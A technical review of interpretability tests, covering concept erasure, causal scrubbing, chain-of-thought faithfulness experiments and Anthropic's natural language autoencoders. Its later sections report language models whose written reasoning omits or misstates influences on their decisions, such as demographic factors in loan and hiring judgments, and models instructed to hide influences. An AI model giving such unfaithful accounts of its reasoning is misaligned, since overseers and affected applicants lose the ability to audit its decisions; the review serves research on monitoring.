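| Mean projection | 79.5 (94.0) | 65.4 (93.9) | 86.9 (94.1) |
| LEACE | 86.8 (93.7) | 71.0 (94.0) | 90.2 (94.0) |

With INLP, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of the three properties, probably because this run used 779 and 765 directions. Removing that many random directions from a vector of 768 numbers leaves almost nothing. INLP's own directions probably overlap more, so removing them leaves a little more of the vector.

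Mean projection and LEACE passed the random control for all three properties, and returning the correct labels brought accuracy back to about 97%. So BERT does use grammatical information, but much less than the first experiment suggested. Removing dependency labels with LEACE lowers accuracy by 7 points, compared with 87 in the 2020 experiment. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues did not have the data to repeat the phrase-boundary test, so the clearest example of readable but unused information still depends on INLP.

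Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, derived their eraser by asking for the smallest edit that defeats every linear classifier. For a vector x with average μ, the formula is:

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ)

W is a whitening matrix, which rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction and their components are uncorrelated. P keeps only the directions in which the whitened vectors vary together with the labels. W⁺ reverses the whitening, and the formula subtracts the result from x. For a single concept with two values this simplifies to:

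r(x) = x − c [cᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)] / [cᵀ Σ⁻¹ c]

Here c lists the covariance of each number in the vector with the concept, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the vectors.

The four states with the key and the guard have the same numbers as an example in the paper, so we can check the formula by hand. The average state is (0, 0). The first number has covariance 0 with guard and the second has covariance 1, so c = (0, 1). The rows of Σ are (1, 1) and (1, 2), so the numerator in square brackets equals the second number minus the first, which is guard, and the denominator equals 1. LEACE therefore subtracts (0, guard) from the state and leaves (key, key).

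| Key, guard | Original state | After INLP | After mean projection | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | (1, 2) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| +1, −1 | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| −1, +1 | (−1, 0) | (0, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| −1, −1 | (−1, −2) | (0, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Mean squared distance moved | | 3 | 2 | 1 |

All three methods hide the guard completely. Mean projection keeps the key in the first number but erases it from the second, so an actor that reads only the second number would lose both the guard and the key with mean projection, but only the guard with LEACE.

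The guarantee comes from a proof by Belrose and colleagues that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess if and only if the average vector is the same for every label. After LEACE, the states with a guard and the states without one both average (0, 0). LEACE makes the averages equal with the smallest mean squared change of any edit that multiplies the vector by a matrix and adds a constant.

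The choice of erasure method can also change at which layer a property appears to matter. When Belrose and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one BERT layer at a time, INLP, which removed 360 dimensions, had its largest effect at layer 6, while LEACE, which removed 17, had its largest effect at layer 11.

They then used LEACE to erase part-of-speech information from every layer of larger language models in turn. The prediction error of LLaMA 7B rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. An older eraser that ignores correlations between the numbers in the vector raised it to 3.24, worse than predicting words from their frequency alone (2.90). They note that using only the older eraser would have led them to overestimate how much the model relies on parts of speech.

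### What linear erasers miss and what else they remove

LEACE prevents only linear classifiers from detecting the removed concept. Suppose one number in an agent's state is −1 or 1, equally often, when a guard is near, and 0 when no guard is near. The average is 0 in both cases, so LEACE leaves that number unchanged, and a network that computes its absolute value can still detect the guard. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives a two-dimensional example in which a curved boundary still separates two groups after LEACE.

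Elazar and colleagues had already seen signs of this in BERT. When they removed the coarse part of speech from any one of the first seven layers with the word visible, probes on later layers lost only about 6 to 13 points of accuracy. The later layers had reconstructed most of what INLP removed, perhaps from nonlinear traces or from other words in the sentence. A necessity test on a hidden vector may therefore show no effect because a copy of the concept survived.

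*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that even the linear guarantee holds only for the data used to fit the eraser. In *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026), freshly trained linear probes on new data still reached balanced accuracies of 0.663 and 0.730 (chance is 0.5) after LEACE had removed one direction, compared with 0.893 and 0.927 after a random direction was removed. An experimenter should therefore retrain a probe, preferably a nonlinear one, on new data after every erasure.

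*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) introduces a nonlinear eraser called LEOPARD and reports that the concept becomes steadily harder to recover as the eraser keeps fewer dimensions, so the strongest erasure again risks removing a lot besides the target. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that reliably hiding a concept from every nonlinear reader without damaging the vector requires detailed knowledge of how the data arise. *MANCE* (2026) addresses the side effects by restricting any eraser's edits to the region that natural vectors occupy. This should make off-distribution states less likely, but it doesn't guarantee that the concept is gone.

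Erasers also remove things that resemble the target. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) shows that if two unit directions u and v have inner product ρ, projecting out v shrinks u to a length of √(1 − ρ²). If the directions for the key and the guard have ρ = 0.6, erasing the guard direction shrinks the key direction to 80% of its length. A different linear edit can keep the key at full strength, but it has to stretch another direction by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²). That factor is 1.25 when ρ = 0.6 and about 7 when ρ = 0.99, which could easily push the state off-distribution. Belrose and colleagues ran into a related problem when they erased part-of-speech information from every layer. In some models the vectors grew without limit until the researchers blended LEACE with an ordinary projection.

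The problem gets worse when an experimenter erases many concepts at once. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) describes a case in which the concept to erase has as many independent dimensions as the vector itself. LEACE then returns a vector of zeros, even though some of the covariances are small, because it has to eliminate all of them. Removing all the claims in a long description together could therefore delete most of the state, and the resulting change in behaviour would be weak evidence about the claims.

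In the four states above, the key and the guard were statistically independent. When two facts are correlated, erasing one from the vector can still leave it recoverable by combining the vector with the other fact. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* proves this for a concept correlated with a task label. If a vector carries no information about the concept by itself but is still informative about the label, it must reveal something about the concept when combined with the label. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) tested for this leakage by training separate probes within each task label. On a dataset of biographies, most erasure methods met the linear criterion but still leaked heavily. Similarly, if an experimenter erases the guard from a DreamerV3 agent's h, the actor might still infer it by combining h with what z contains about the key.

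### Keeping the description true and resampling the rest

Causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research published in 2022, is a way to run the sufficiency test without needing to find any directions. In its simplest form, the experimenter replaces the hidden state with another recorded state that the same description fits.

The full method tests more detailed hypotheses, about which part of a network computes what. Redwood's main example is a small network that decides whether a sequence of parentheses is balanced. The first claim was that three attention heads, the components that move information between positions, pass the important information directly to the output. Two check that the sequence starts with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of opening and closing ones. The third checks that the nesting depth, counted from the right, never goes negative.

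Suppose the input is "(())", which is balanced. According to the hypothesis, the first two heads can take their outputs from any other sequence that passes the first check, such as "())(". The third can take its output from any sequence that passes the depth check, such as "()))". Everything else that feeds into the output can come from a random sequence. Neither example replacement is balanced, but if the hypothesis is right, the network should still answer "balanced".

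The algorithm repeats this procedure further back in the network. If the hypothesis also covers how a head computes its check, each input to that head comes from another sequence that agrees on the relevant feature. A single run testing Redwood's most detailed hypothesis combined activations from up to 51 sequences.

The score compares the network's average loss, a measure of its prediction error, with two reference points:

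recovered = (L₀ − L_scrubbed) / (L₀ − L_model)

L_model is the loss of the intact network, 0.0003 in this experiment, and L₀ is its loss when the correct answers are randomly shuffled. Adding claims about how the first two heads work gave a score of 88%, adding a claim about the third head instead gave 84%, and adding both gave 72%. Redwood concluded that the explanation was reasonably accurate but incomplete or slightly wrong in several places.

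I would be more cautious about the 72%, because it corresponds to a loss of 1.22. About 26% of the sequences in the dataset were balanced, so a program that ignored its input and always gave "balanced" a probability of 26% would have a loss of only 0.57. The score looks high because L₀ is very large, about 4.4 working backwards from these figures. L₀ is that large because the network's predictions are so confident that shuffled answers incur a large penalty. Some of the lost performance may also be an artefact of combining activations from different sequences.

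Causal scrubbing was more clearly useful for improving a hypothesis. Redwood also studied induction, a language model's tendency to continue a repeated pattern, such as predicting "B" after "A B … A". The standard explanation of how a two-layer model does this recovered only 35% of the performance. Redwood then revised the explanation so that the model could compare three consecutive tokens instead of one and use two more routes for information. The revised explanation recovered 86%.

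### How a wrong hypothesis can score well

The score depends on average loss, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. If scrubbing raises the loss by 0.3 on half the inputs and lowers it by 0.3 on the other half, the score is 100% recovery even though the network's output has changed on every input. The sufficiency gap avoids this problem because it averages distances, which can't be negative.

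Redwood describes two subtler ways an incomplete hypothesis can look good. In one, a network follows a rule of thumb and has a separate mechanism that suppresses the rule when it doesn't apply. On inputs where the rule does apply, the mechanism only does harm, so scrubbing it away improves performance and can hide the damage from other omissions.

The other case involves noise. Suppose two internal signals each have a variance of 1 and always rise and fall together, so their sum has a variance of 4. If the hypothesis leaves out this correlation, causal scrubbing draws the two signals from different inputs, and the variance of the sum falls to 2. If that variation was interfering with the network's answer, the scrubbed network does better than it should, and the hypothesis scores higher because it missed the correlation.

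Correlations in the recorded states can hide a misnamed feature as well as an omission. If every recorded state with a guard nearby also has a red light, the descriptions "a guard is near" and "the light is red" allow the same swaps, so they get the same score.

Redwood replies that any explanation of a network is provisional and later evidence can overturn it. To find that evidence, it proposes letting an adversary make the hypothesis more specific in whatever way changes the scrubbed behaviour most. In the noise example, the adversary would add the missing correlation, the two signals would again come from the same input, and the score would fall. I think this is a reasonable answer to cancelling errors, but it depends on the adversary finding the omission. The method also can't distinguish the guard from the red light without new data.

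The authors became less confident in the method. A few months after publication, one of them wrote that they had been wrong to think they knew how to interpret the scores. In a later review, Buck Shlegeris, also an author and possibly the same one, called the metric the most reasonable available but said that the poor scores had led the team to abandon interpretability research. He suspected that one reason few others had adopted causal scrubbing was that it makes explanations look bad. Someone replying to the review pointed to successful uses on very small models, including one in which an existing explanation of modular arithmetic held up well.

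Geiger (2025) places both tests in this section, concept erasure and causal scrubbing, within a common framework of causal abstraction, which uses a simple causal model to represent the detailed workings of a network. The framework helps in comparing the methods, but it doesn't supply the data they need.

Causal scrubbing needs other inputs that match the hypothesis exactly, and very few may match a long description. Redwood's example is a text with a particular first name at three exact positions and a surname at three others, which probably occurs only once on the web. Redwood's published algorithm includes the original input among the permitted replacements, so if nothing else matches, the algorithm replaces the input with itself and the hypothesis passes automatically. The same would happen with a description so detailed that it fits only one recorded state of an agent, so an experimenter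 should report how many different states each description allowed.

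## Altered steps and unmentioned influences in language models' written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called a chain of thought, reads like a model's description of its own decision, and several research groups have proposed monitoring models by reading it. A chain of thought is easier to test than a hidden vector because an experimenter can edit the words directly, without first finding the directions that represent a concept.

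A model's written reasoning can help cause its answer as well as describe how the model reached it, because the model uses every word it has written so far as input when it produces the next one. A necessity test on a step measures this causal role. Even if the answer depends on every sentence in the text, it could also depend on a factor that no sentence mentions.

### Cutting, corrupting and replacing the text

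In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) altered models' written reasoning in four ways. First, they cut it off early and asked for the answer immediately. If a model gives the same answer after two of ten sentences as it does after all ten, it didn't need the other eight. Second, they inserted a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue. If the answer stays the same, the model did not follow the altered reasoning to its conclusion.

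The other two changes tested rival explanations of why written reasoning improves accuracy. Replacing the reasoning with a string of dots gave the model the same room for extra computation but didn't produce the improvement, so extra computation alone could not explain it. Paraphrasing the reasoning, which changes the wording but keeps the meaning, did not lower accuracy. A drop would have suggested that particular phrases carried hidden information.

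Cutting or corrupting the written reasoning often changed the answer on some tasks but rarely did on others. On most tasks, larger models relied on the reasoning less than smaller ones did.

### When a model follows a false step

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) looked for the cause of this variation. They gave Gemma-2-9B-IT, a small model from Google, questions from GSM8K (school mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) and BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning puzzles). They kept the 7,691 cases in which it answered correctly after at least three written steps. Then they altered one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. They might change a 2 to a 7, rule out the correct option or confidently assert a wrong one. They sorted the resulting 21,238 continuations into three groups with the help of a second language model.

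| Questions | Accuracy before alteration (%) | Passes over the error silently (%) | Corrects the error openly (%) | Follows the error to a wrong answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5 | 94.5 | 1.6 | 3.9 |
| MMLU | 74.8 | 41.5 | 36.3 | 22.3 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 40.9 |

The rows differ in more than difficulty, because at this stage only the GSM8K alterations changed numbers or arithmetic operations. Jia and Mu therefore also changed numbers in a hard task, the multistep arithmetic problems in BIG-Bench Hard. In 939 additional continuations, the model followed the error 64.5% of the time, 16 times the rate on GSM8K. Adding 1 to a number had about as much effect as more than doubling it.

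Difficulty cannot explain the whole 16-fold rise. When the alterations used words instead of numbers, the model followed the error 18.6% of the time on multistep arithmetic and 6.5% of the time on GSM8K, which is less than a threefold rise. The 18.6% is also well below the average for BIG-Bench Hard. Much of the 16-fold rise must come from putting a false number into a hard calculation.

Jia and Mu also fitted a regression in which difficulty accounts for 98.8% of the explained variation, but this figure doesn't show how much of the total variation the regression explains. Their comparison within MMLU is more convincing, because the 29 subjects share the same format and kinds of alteration. The model followed the error in 7.5% of cases in high-school psychology and 53.7% in global facts.

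Some of the rates are probably too high. Two people labelled a random sample and found that the model had followed the error in 24% of the BIG-Bench Hard cases, compared with 44% according to the study's own labels. They found 15% for MMLU and 0% for GSM8K, so the order of the datasets stayed the same.

Redundancy would produce roughly this pattern. The model can still see the question as it continues, so on an easy problem it can work out the answer again, much as the toy agent can use an open door when it loses the key. On a hard problem, reworking the answer is less reliable, and the written step has more influence. The 94.5% on GSM8K therefore doesn't show that the model made no use of the original steps.

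DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model trained specifically to reason, was less accurate than Gemma on all three datasets, yet it followed the error in only 16.8% of cases on BIG-Bench Hard and 2.7% on MMLU. It may have read the false step and rejected it, which would still mean it used the text. The labels can't show whether this happened, because the distinction between silently passing over an error and correcting it depends on the judging model's instructions. Across four wordings of those instructions, the share of Gemma's recoveries labelled as silent ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%.

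### Deleting one step at a time

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, deleted steps instead of corrupting them. They removed one sentence of a model's reasoning, showed the model the rest and asked for the answer again. Their necessity score is the share of sentences whose removal changes the answer. Their sufficiency score is the share of sentences that reproduce the answer when the model sees no other sentence of its reasoning. The method needs no access to a model's internals, so they could apply it to 16 models, including commercial ones.

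On short film reviews, GPT-5.4 changed its verdict after 0.1% of the removals and Claude Opus 4.6-R after 14.8%. On medical questions, Claude Opus 4.6-R changed its answer after only 1.7%. Basu and Chakraborty call reasoning "decorative" if removals rarely change the answer and the reasoning does little to improve accuracy.

They consider the objection that the steps might be redundant, and answer it with a bound. Suppose that a model has k independent routes to its answer, each sufficient by itself. Removing one step can break at most one route in k, so they reason that:

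necessity ≤ 1/k, and therefore k ≤ 1/necessity

With a necessity of 0.1%, this inequality gives GPT-5.4 at most 1,000 routes. Basu and Chakraborty misread it as at least 1,000, which they call implausible for a choice between "positive" and "negative", and so they reject redundancy as an explanation. But two routes are enough for a necessity of zero, because if the experimenter breaks either one, the other still leads to the answer.

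In the paper's example, GPT-5.4 took five steps to judge the review "very, very slow", most of which repeat in different words that slowness is bad. Deleting one of these leaves the same point in the others. The prompt also contains the review, so the model can still judge it directly, whichever steps are deleted.

The second score is also hard to interpret because the review was visible. GPT-5.4 reproduced its verdict from a single step 98.2% of the time, but it could have taken the verdict from the review. The test lacked a control prompt with the review and no reasoning, which would be equivalent to the empty input that Carton and colleagues used to correct their scores for human rationales.

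Removing all the reasoning at once gives better evidence that a model doesn't need it. When Basu and Chakraborty asked for the verdict directly, DeepSeek-V3.2 was about 1 percentage point more accurate on the reviews than with written reasoning, and Claude Opus was about 5 points more accurate. So neither model needed written reasoning to maintain its accuracy on this task, although removing it may have changed some individual verdicts.

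The study's highest scores are doubtful for a different reason. OpenAI's o4-mini changed its verdict after 88.3% of the removals, and Basu and Chakraborty conclude that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks produces genuine reasoning. But when o4-mini was given the review and only one reasoning step, it reproduced its original verdict just 1.6% of the time, while guessing between the two possible verdicts would have matched about half the time. The scoring program probably could not find a verdict in many of the replies and counted them as changes.

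The study had one scoring error, in the program that read answers about news topics. Correcting it lowered Claude Opus's necessity score from 73% to 3.5%. Unreadable replies would raise necessity scores, so they would not explain GPT-5.4's low score.

### Editing the words or the vectors behind them

Altering a reasoning step can change a model's answer because the model uses the new content, or because the text no longer makes sense. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) distinguished these cases with problems in which each alteration has a predictable result. The model receives a list of invented facts that link made-up names, follows a chain of two to six of them and writes down the name it reaches at each step. If the experimenter replaces the name at step 2 with another from the list, the facts determine what the new answer should be.

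The researchers either rewrote the name in the text or left the text unchanged and replaced the internal vectors at that position with vectors from a run in which the model had written the other name. With Qwen3-4B, rewriting the text produced the predicted answer in 88.2% of cases. Replacing the vectors at the study's main layer did so in 76.9%, compared with 11.3% when they put the same vectors at a random position.

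Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that editing the text overstates how far a model relies on its written steps. It is at least as plausible that replacing the vectors understates that reliance. The replacement affects only one layer and those after it, so later words can still draw on the original name through the earlier layers. Even replacing the vectors for the underlying fact in the prompt, which the model has to use, produced the predicted answer in only 83% of cases.

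Longer problems weakened the effect in a smaller model, the reverse of what Jia and Mu found with harder questions. For Qwen3-1.7B, the vector replacement's success rate fell from 68.4% on two-step problems to 29.7% on six-step problems. But this test requires the model to complete all the remaining steps correctly. A weak model can use the replacement name but miss the predicted answer because it makes a mistake in a later step, and longer problems have more steps where this can happen.

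### Keeping only the concepts that reasoning and answer share

In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared a model's internal state with and without written reasoning. They recorded the vector from which the model produces its answer, once after the question alone and once after the question and the reasoning. They then passed each vector through a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a vector as a sum of a few patterns from a large learned dictionary. They treat the patterns active in both vectors as the concepts that the reasoning and the direct answer share.

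In their necessity test, they subtracted the shared patterns from the direct-answer vector and measured how far the answer's probability fell. The drop, averaged over layers, ranged from 0.037 for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K to 0.924 for Qwen3-8B on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Removing the same number of patterns that were active only in the direct-answer run had almost no effect. Removing the shared patterns after the model had written its reasoning caused similarly large drops.

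They then did the reverse, keeping the shared patterns and discarding the rest of the vector:

recovery = (p_kept − p_zero) / (p_full − p_zero)

Here p_full is the answer's probability with the intact vector, p_kept is its probability with only the shared patterns kept, and p_zero is its probability with the whole vector replaced by zeros. The mean recovery was 1.05, compared with 0.45 for an equally large random selection of active patterns.

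A recovery above 1 means that the answer is more likely with part of the vector than with all of it, so the discarded part affects the answer. For example, if p_full is 0.70 and p_zero is 0.20, a recovery of 1.05 corresponds to a p_kept of 0.725. Wang and colleagues suggest that the discarded part had been interfering with the answer. The increase may also be an artefact, since an ordinary question would not produce a vector made up only of shared patterns.

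A mean recovery near 1 can result from deviations in opposite directions that cancel out, as can the average loss in causal scrubbing. The random comparison is also less demanding than it appears, because it draws from all the active patterns in the direct-answer run, and on average between a third and three quarters of those are shared.

Even a recovery of exactly 1 in every case wouldn't show that the written reasoning determines the answer. The retention test uses the run without reasoning, and the study includes only questions on which the model gives the same answer with and without reasoning, so the shared patterns might largely encode the chosen answer.

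Wang and colleagues checked for this by leaving intact the patterns that an answer letter activates by itself, and the effect hardly changed. But a model may represent "option B fits best" differently from an isolated letter B. Wang and colleagues also found that some shared concepts with large effects never appeared in the written reasoning.

### Reasoning steps without words

Some experimental models do part of their reasoning without words. Coconut feeds the model's final internal vector back in as the next input instead of converting it into a word. CODI trains a model to compress written reasoning into a short series of such vectors. Each vector counts as a step and resembles a world-model agent's latent state more closely than a sentence does.

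In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) replaced one of six such steps with zeros and counted how often the final answer changed. On GSM8K, the answer changed in 10% to 20% of cases or more for several models. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, the rate mostly stayed below 10%. The effect also depended on which step they removed, and in several models the middle steps mattered most.

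They also stopped the process after each step and recorded when the model could first give the correct answer. On CommonsenseQA, most of the gains came within the first few steps, while on GSM8K they often continued to the sixth. These curves can never fall, because a question counts as solved from its first correct answer onward, even if the model would get it wrong at a later step. On multiple-choice questions, lucky guesses also raise the curves.

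Replacing a step with a vector of zeros may itself disrupt the model, so some of the changed answers may be artefacts. A low rate of changed answers doesn't show that a step is unused either. Li and colleagues traced how changing one step affected later ones. In written reasoning, the strongest effects usually ran from one step to the next, but in wordless reasoning they often skipped steps, so information could reach the answer without passing through the step set to zero.

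### Influences that the reasoning never mentions

All these experiments change the written reasoning or the model's internal representation of it. To test whether the reasoning is a complete description, an experiment has to change what the reasoning leaves out.

Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, apply a version of this idea within the text. They identify a minimal set of steps that justifies the answer and ask how much the other steps still help to predict it. In information theory, this is a conditional mutual information:

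I(answer; other steps | question, supporting steps)

The measure is zero if the rest of the reasoning adds nothing to the prediction once the question and the supporting steps are known. Because it conditions on the question, it cannot detect a detail in the question that influences the answer without appearing in any step.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) tested for an influence that models leave out of their written reasoning in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one experiment, they arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the correct option was always "(A)". The models then chose "(A)" more often on new questions and wrote plausible justifications that did not mention the pattern. This approach only finds influences that a researcher has thought of and planted.

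In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search for influences on more realistic decisions. They asked seven models to judge job applications, loan applications and university admissions. For each task, a program grouped the applications into ten clusters of similar texts and took three from each. A language model read these 30 texts, without seeing any decisions, and proposed factors that might influence them. It also wrote instructions for adding each factor to an application, removing it and recognising it in a model's reasoning.

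Following these instructions, the system produced two versions of each application that were meant to differ only in that factor. Another model checked for unintended differences, which eliminated 42% of the candidate factors. The model under test then made a decision on each version. Arcuschin and colleagues concluded that the factor had influenced the model's decisions if the two decisions differed significantly more often in one direction than in the other, after a correction for testing many factors.

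A factor counted as unmentioned only if it appeared as a reason in no more than 30% of the pairs in which the decision changed. Repeating the factor from the application did not count as a mention, but dismissing it as irrelevant did. The table lists some of the largest effects and some less expected ones.

| Decision | Version that the model favoured | Model | Difference in acceptance rate (percentage points) |
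|---|---|---|---|
| Job interview | female applicant | Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.1 |
| Job interview | Black applicant | QwQ-32B | 5.1 |
| Job interview | stronger Spanish | QwQ-32B | 4.0 |
| Loan | applicant from an ethnic minority | Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0 |
| Loan | proficient English | Gemma 3 27B | 4.8 |
| Loan | formal tone | Gemma 3 27B | 4.4 |
| Loan | minority religion | Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.7 |
| University place | female applicant | QwQ-32B | 6.0 |

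To test the method, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to favour or disfavour certain factors. The system found 34 of the 40 influences that the model was told to hide, and correctly excluded all 40 that it was told to state. The results on real influences are less certain, because about a third of the detected effects have 95% confidence intervals that include zero, and the versions may still differ in ways that the check missed.

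A single sentence about religion in a loan application reversed Claude Sonnet 4's decision, although the financial details were identical. In one response the debt-to-income ratio was an insurmountable problem, and in the other the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed it. A reader could predict each decision from its reasoning but would not learn why the same ratio received different weight. Each response might therefore pass a necessity test on the sentence about debt and still be incomplete.

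The effects in the table are not sufficiency gaps. Let a be the number of pairs in which the model accepts only the version it generally favours, b the number in which it accepts only the other version, and N the number of pairs. Treating each recorded decision as certain:

effect = (a − b) / N

gap = (a + b) / N

Changes in opposite directions cancel out in the effect but add up in the gap. For religion, an effect of 3.7 points over 2,500 loan applications means that about 92 more decisions changed in one direction than in the other. The reported p-value implies a total of roughly 350 changed decisions, or 14% of the pairs, with about 220 in one direction and 130 in the other.

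Many of those 350 changes may have nothing to do with religion, because a slight change in wording can change the decision on a borderline application. A useful control would be to add an irrelevant sentence of the same length and count how many decisions change.

### Whether the omission is only brevity

No explanation lists every factor, so reasoning that omits one isn't necessarily misleading. An effect of 3.7 points leaves most decisions unchanged, and the reasoning for those decisions doesn't have to mention religion. Arcuschin and colleagues also accept that some of the factors they detect may be legitimate criteria that the reasoning leaves out.

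Their main protection against this objection is to look for mentions only where the decision changed, but the estimate above weakens it. Suppose religion caused only the surplus of 92 changes and chance caused the rest. A model that cited religion exactly when it caused a change would then cite it in about 26% of the 350 changed pairs. That is below the 30% threshold, so the system would still classify religion as unmentioned. The actual figure was 12.4%, so even on this assumption about half of the appropriate mentions are missing. If religion also caused some changes in the opposite direction, the shortfall is larger.

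Models do not seem to leave influences unmentioned mainly for lack of space. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, while GPT-4.1 mentioned it in 6%. QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason at length, had as many unmentioned influences on its loan decisions as a related model without that training.

Mentioning a factor can also mislead readers more than omitting it, if the explanation falsely says the factor had no effect. In some loan decisions, Grok described applicants' heritage as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". The testing system often counts such a remark as a mention and drops the factor from the results, even if it affected the decision.

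In either case, the reasoning is incomplete for someone who relies on it to predict or audit decisions. To test whether brevity is the cause, an experimenter could repeat the paired test, this time asking the model to list every factor that influenced it. If the missing factor then appeared mainly in cases where it had changed the decision, brevity would be a good explanation.

Longer explanations may not be enough to make a model's answer depend on more of its written steps. When Basu and Chakraborty asked DeepSeek-V3.2 to explain why each step was necessary, its reasoning grew from an average of 12.3 steps to 17.6, but the share of steps whose removal changed the answer rose only from 14.1% to 15.4%.

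## Deleting and rewriting claims in Anthropic's text descriptions of activations

A language model's written reasoning becomes part of its input, so an experimenter can test a step by editing the words. A description of a hidden vector is generated by a second model and never given to the first. To test a claim in the description, the experimenter has to convert the edited words into a change inside the first model. In May 2026, Anthropic published a method for doing this. Earlier tests dealt with labels of a few words for single neurons, which are much simpler descriptions.

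### Labels for single neurons

A neuron is a single number inside a network, and it fires when that number is above zero. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI used GPT-4 to write labels such as "days of the week" for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. To score a label, they had GPT-4 use it to predict the neuron's activity on ten text excerpts, then correlated the predictions with the real activity.

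Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 labels that scored at least 0.8. Only about 0.6% of labels scored that high. They read each label as a claim that the neuron fires on everything the label covers and on nothing else. On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the examples their labels covered, and the labels covered 50% of the examples the neurons fired on. One neuron labeled as firing on days of the week fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia.

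GPT-4's scores did not reflect such errors because the ten excerpts were the five on which the neuron was most active and five random ones. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The label gets a perfect score unless a random excerpt contains "2001".

Huang and colleagues then tested whether the model uses these neurons as their labels suggest. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model answers 2024. If the neurons labelled "years" carry the year, replacing their values with those from a run on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. This necessity test is more demanding because the answer has to change in the way the label predicts.

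The tasks involved numbers, verb tenses and capital cities. On most of them, swapping the neurons with the best-scoring relevant labels had about the same effect as swapping an equal number of random neurons. Swapping neurons chosen by their number labels had more effect than swapping random ones, but much less than swapping the neurons most active on the relevant words. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons most active on those words accounted for 80% of the effect.

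Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer, possibly because many neurons carry the same information. But this redundancy can't explain why the labels performed so badly, since groups of the same size chosen by the simpler method had strong effects.

### Turning a vector into English and back

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents Anthropic's method for describing a whole activation at once. An activation is the hidden vector of numbers that a language model computes at one layer for one token, which is a word or part of a word. The method uses a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which consists of two modified copies of the model under study.

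The first copy, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt in which the activation replaces one word's numerical encoding. It writes a description that is four or five short passages long. The second copy, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the activation. It reads the description without seeing the activation and outputs a vector.

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never been given an activation in place of a word. Training therefore starts with summaries written by another model, Claude Opus 4.5, which reads the beginning of a text and guesses what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns the reverse.

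The two copies then train together. At each step, the verbalizer describes a batch of activations, and the reconstructor converts the descriptions into vectors. Regression trains the reconstructor to reduce the squared distance between each vector and the original activation. Reinforcement learning trains the verbalizer, with higher rewards for descriptions that lead to smaller distances. A penalty for departing from the verbalizer's earlier writing style helps keep the text readable.

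The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − (mean squared distance from activation to reconstruction) / (mean squared distance from activation to average activation)

A reconstructor that always output the average activation would have an FVE of 0, and a perfect one would have 1. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, whose FVE was about 0.3 to 0.4 after training on summaries and later reached 0.6 to 0.8. The researchers first scaled all activations to the same length, so FVE doesn't reflect any information in a vector's length.

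### Deleting a claim and rebuilding the vector

The descriptions contain many false claims. To study them, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 verbalizer on ordinary texts and had Claude Haiku 4.5 pick out the claims that could be checked against the text. For a passage on Korean historical records, the verbalizer might correctly name the dynasty but also mention a chronicle the passage never cites. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post from the summer 2026 cohort of the MATS research programme, puts the accuracy of this verbalizer's claims at 64% for themes, 28% for named entities and 24% for details.

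Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then deleted one claim at a time and measured how much the reconstruction error rose. It rose more when they deleted true claims than false ones. Among the false claims, deleting those related to the text raised the error more than deleting unrelated ones. Both trends were noisy, and they call the reconstructor only a weak check on individual claims.

This test has the same form as ERASER's comprehensiveness score, but it measures how much the reconstructor depends on a claim. The language model under study never runs with the altered vector, so its behaviour doesn't affect the result.

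A small effect from deleting a claim is also ambiguous, because the descriptions repeat themselves. The one in Anthropic's poetry example mentions a rabbit in several passages, so deleting one mention leaves the others for the reconstructor to use. The reconstructor also trained on complete descriptions, so a gap may itself affect the result.

Most of the reconstruction may depend on a small part of the text. According to the MATS post, earlier work on three-paragraph descriptions found that removing the last paragraph, which is about the final token, ruins the reconstruction, while removing the other two barely affects it.

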